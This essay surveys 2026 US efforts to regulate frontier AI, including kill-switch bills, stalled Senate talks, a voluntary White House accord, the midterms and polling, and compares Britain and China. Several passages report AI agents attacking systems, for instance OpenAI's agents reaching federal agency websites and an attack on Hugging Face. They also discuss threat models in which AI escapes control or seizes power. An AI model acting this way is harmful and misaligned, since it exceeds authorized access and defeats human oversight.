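In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for 30 days before release. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that even this request met resistance inside the administration, and that many Democrats preferred to wait for the midterm elections before negotiating a law. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

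The attack by OpenAI's agents in July gave the control argument its first major real-world example. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that lawmakers introduced both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role. Lawmakers wrote the kill-switch bill before news of the attack broke, but the news probably still helped the bill get attention. On September 9, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, cited the attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Their bill would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

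That same week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that many people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." According to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, Hawley announced an investigation of the attack and Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress on AI. But Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about extinction. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

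On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Two days later Trump said the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, an objection that would matter even if the danger were real.

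Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, drew the opposite conclusion from almost the same observation. In Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), he said he had never seen an industry ask for oversight and that Washington was "pushing an open door". The executives' request is some evidence that they were worried, but it doesn't show how strict a law they would accept.

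### A Republican bill about control

Two days after Trump's posts, John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act. The bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to be able to switch it off, but would let the company decide whether to do so. Kennedy argued for it entirely on grounds of control. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports his warning that an AI system able to improve itself might escape effective human control. He also talked about a product that could become "an independent species, like the 'Terminator'", according to RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026).

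Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. Paul's objection alone doesn't show how the Senate would have voted, but Kennedy saw "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI.

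### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

The most promising Senate bill focused on weaponization. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, had introduced an AI accountability bill in 2023, and a committee approved it in 2024. They were now revising it with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. The Wall Street Journal described the revised bill as aimed at catastrophic risks from nuclear or biological threats that AI makes possible. "This is scary stuff," Cruz said on television. Thune spoke more vaguely of putting guardrails around the "more consequential threats".

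The draft seems to have been broader than that description. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which relied on a Senate aide and lobbyists, said the draft would create a duty of care. The Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. The section about courts would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

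Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by September 11 the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) described the talks as at a standstill in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that his committee could not take up the bill before the election. Thune blamed the Democrats for not letting it go forward.

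State law was a major difficulty. Cruz wanted federal rules to replace what he called a patchwork of state laws, while Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding the states with a weak federal standard. The Senate had already rejected a broad override by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Little time was left before the election, and Trump seemed unlikely to sign anything. Lawmakers disagreed about the law even though nobody in the reported disputes denied that AI might help someone build a weapon.

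### September 29, 2026

Pressure kept growing in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached the websites of three federal agencies and tried to access an Australian government site. The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that on September 28 the company dropped the release of a new model, Astra 6.1, because it failed internal safety tests.

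The next day Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with six of them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signers as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign.

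In the AI accord they signed with Trump, companies promised four layers of checks: internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording. The first commitment covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and requires companies to make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." Two weeks after calling takeover fears a hoax, Trump signed a document that addressed both weapons and a modest version of loss of control.

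The accord created no legal duties. Mascellino (2026) called it voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, while Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). The accord left open the possibility that Congress might later write the same steps into law. A company that signed could hire a lenient auditor or ignore the audit's findings without penalty.

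Also on September 29, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department set enforceable standards and see new frontier models at least 45 days before release. Companies would report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

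The bill's supporters relied more on distrust of companies' voluntary promises than on the dangers of weaponization or loss of control. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether companies approaching the biggest stock offerings in history would put safety above their share price. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, came closest to the control argument when he said the bill could help "maintain control."

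Cruz objected, saying he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for independent judges. He also repeated his demand that Congress deal with state laws, and warned about the race with China. Two days later, Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that Warner would continue to push the bill after the election.

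### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority, which is still too few to pass a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats need four Republicans. Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

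Several plans for the new Congress focus on control. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and to override only state laws that are less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, has not agreed to the changes. Khanna plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a framework from Cantwell that would make companies report loss of control over their agents. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a House seat and wants independently verified safety standards.

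Some Republicans are still working on AI safety. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who co-sponsored the House kill-switch bill, is one of three leaders of a new House AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. In an Associated Press story that WFTV republished, Cruz said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk." Democrats disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI, because the heads of existing committees would lose some of their authority.

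The table separates the measures that took effect from those that lawmakers only introduced or announced.

| Measure | Main sponsors | Danger they stressed | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | State legislators | Both | Enacted |
| SB 1047 | Wiener (D) | Both | Vetoed in 2024 |
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Both | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Both | Introduced; under revision |
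| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Control | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Mainly control | Introduced |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Control | Paul blocked quick passage |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Safety in general | Cruz blocked quick passage |
| Revised Thune–Klobuchar bill | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Weapons | Talks stalled in September |
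| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Control | Announced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | Control | Planned |
| White House accord | Trump and six executives | Both | Signed, but voluntary |

### Whether weapons persuade conservatives and control does not

People who work on AI policy often claim that the weaponization argument persuades conservatives and security officials, while the control argument persuades few people. The record before 2026 mostly supports this claim. Romney and Jerry Moran limited their plan to weapons and cyberattacks, and the government office that commissioned the Gladstone report worked on nonproliferation. Even in September 2026, the only bill the Republican majority leader backed was presented as a response to nuclear and biological threats.

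The claim doesn't fit well with the rest of 2026. Republicans Kennedy, Nathaniel Moran and Lawler put their names to bills about control. Hawley's bill with Blumenthal directs testers to look for loss of control, and Hawley said lawmakers needed to ensure that frontier models would not "blow up the internet and/or the world." Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called for a rethink of the AI race at a September event where Bernie Sanders also appeared. Trump had favored kill switches before he started calling takeover fears a hoax.

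Kennedy and Sanders describe the danger in similar terms but disagree about the remedy. In December, Sanders called it "insane" to keep expanding a technology that many experts say "we cannot control", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Kennedy wants companies to install a switch and decide for themselves when to use it, whereas Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently. A conservative who accepts the control argument may still want very little regulation.

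Republican opponents also differed in their reasons. Johnson rejected the argument itself, saying that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. Paul wanted to learn more before legislating. Cruz accepted that there were catastrophic risks but objected to the agency's power. Only Johnson's position supports the idea that conservatives find the control argument unconvincing. His other objection, that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, would apply equally to a pause meant to prevent bioweapons.

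The attack on Hugging Face is probably the main reason for the change. Lawmakers could point to a real company that AI agents had broken into, but they had no confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone commit a biological attack. The claim may be right about votes, though. Kennedy thought most of his Republican colleagues were unwilling to act, and a few sponsors aren't enough to prove him wrong. Security officials are even harder to judge because they seldom explain in public what convinced them. Sponsors' speeches are also weak evidence of what persuaded them, since they may choose arguments to suit the audience.

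### What the polls can and cannot show

The opinion poll questions people cite most often don't separate the different dangers of AI. In an AP-NORC poll of US adults in September 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast". Someone could give that answer because they fear bioweapons, losing control of AI, unemployment or higher electricity bills.

The exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite has the same problem. It found that 56% of voters in November considered AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centers, so many may have been thinking about power and water use rather than an AI catastrophe. Democrats can fairly say that voters cared about AI, but not that they endorsed a particular safety bill.

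An older question comes closer to the control argument. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked 805 US adults how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. 55% were very or somewhat worried, up from 44% in 2015. The threat in the question comes from the machines themselves, so it is mainly about control, though a respondent could also have had killer drones in mind. Monmouth asked it before GPT-4 came out and long before the attack on Hugging Face. To find out which argument persuades conservatives, a pollster would have to ask the same people about each danger separately and report the answers by party.

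### Britain and China

Other governments have combined the arguments more easily. At a summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. Britain shifted toward the weaponization argument in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. The institute continued to study loss of control.

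On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham put the control argument first in a statement from his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. He called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law. He differs from Trump more in how he views the danger than in what he has so far required of companies.

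Chinese official documents also treat the two dangers together. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in October 2023, called on countries to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI and to ensure that AI always remains under human control. An official standards committee warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 that AI could make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons easier to develop, and that future systems might gather resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a guiding principle.

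These documents are guidance, however. China's binding rules for public chatbots and similar services, in force since August 2023, deal largely with content and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". "Control" can therefore mean the state's control over what an AI system outputs as well as people's ability to switch it off. American and Chinese officials could both endorse "control" and still disagree about what it requires.

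During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The channel could help with a stolen model or with agents that attack another country's computers, regardless of which danger each side fears more. Trump made clear that he wanted little cooperation beyond that, because the United States was ahead.
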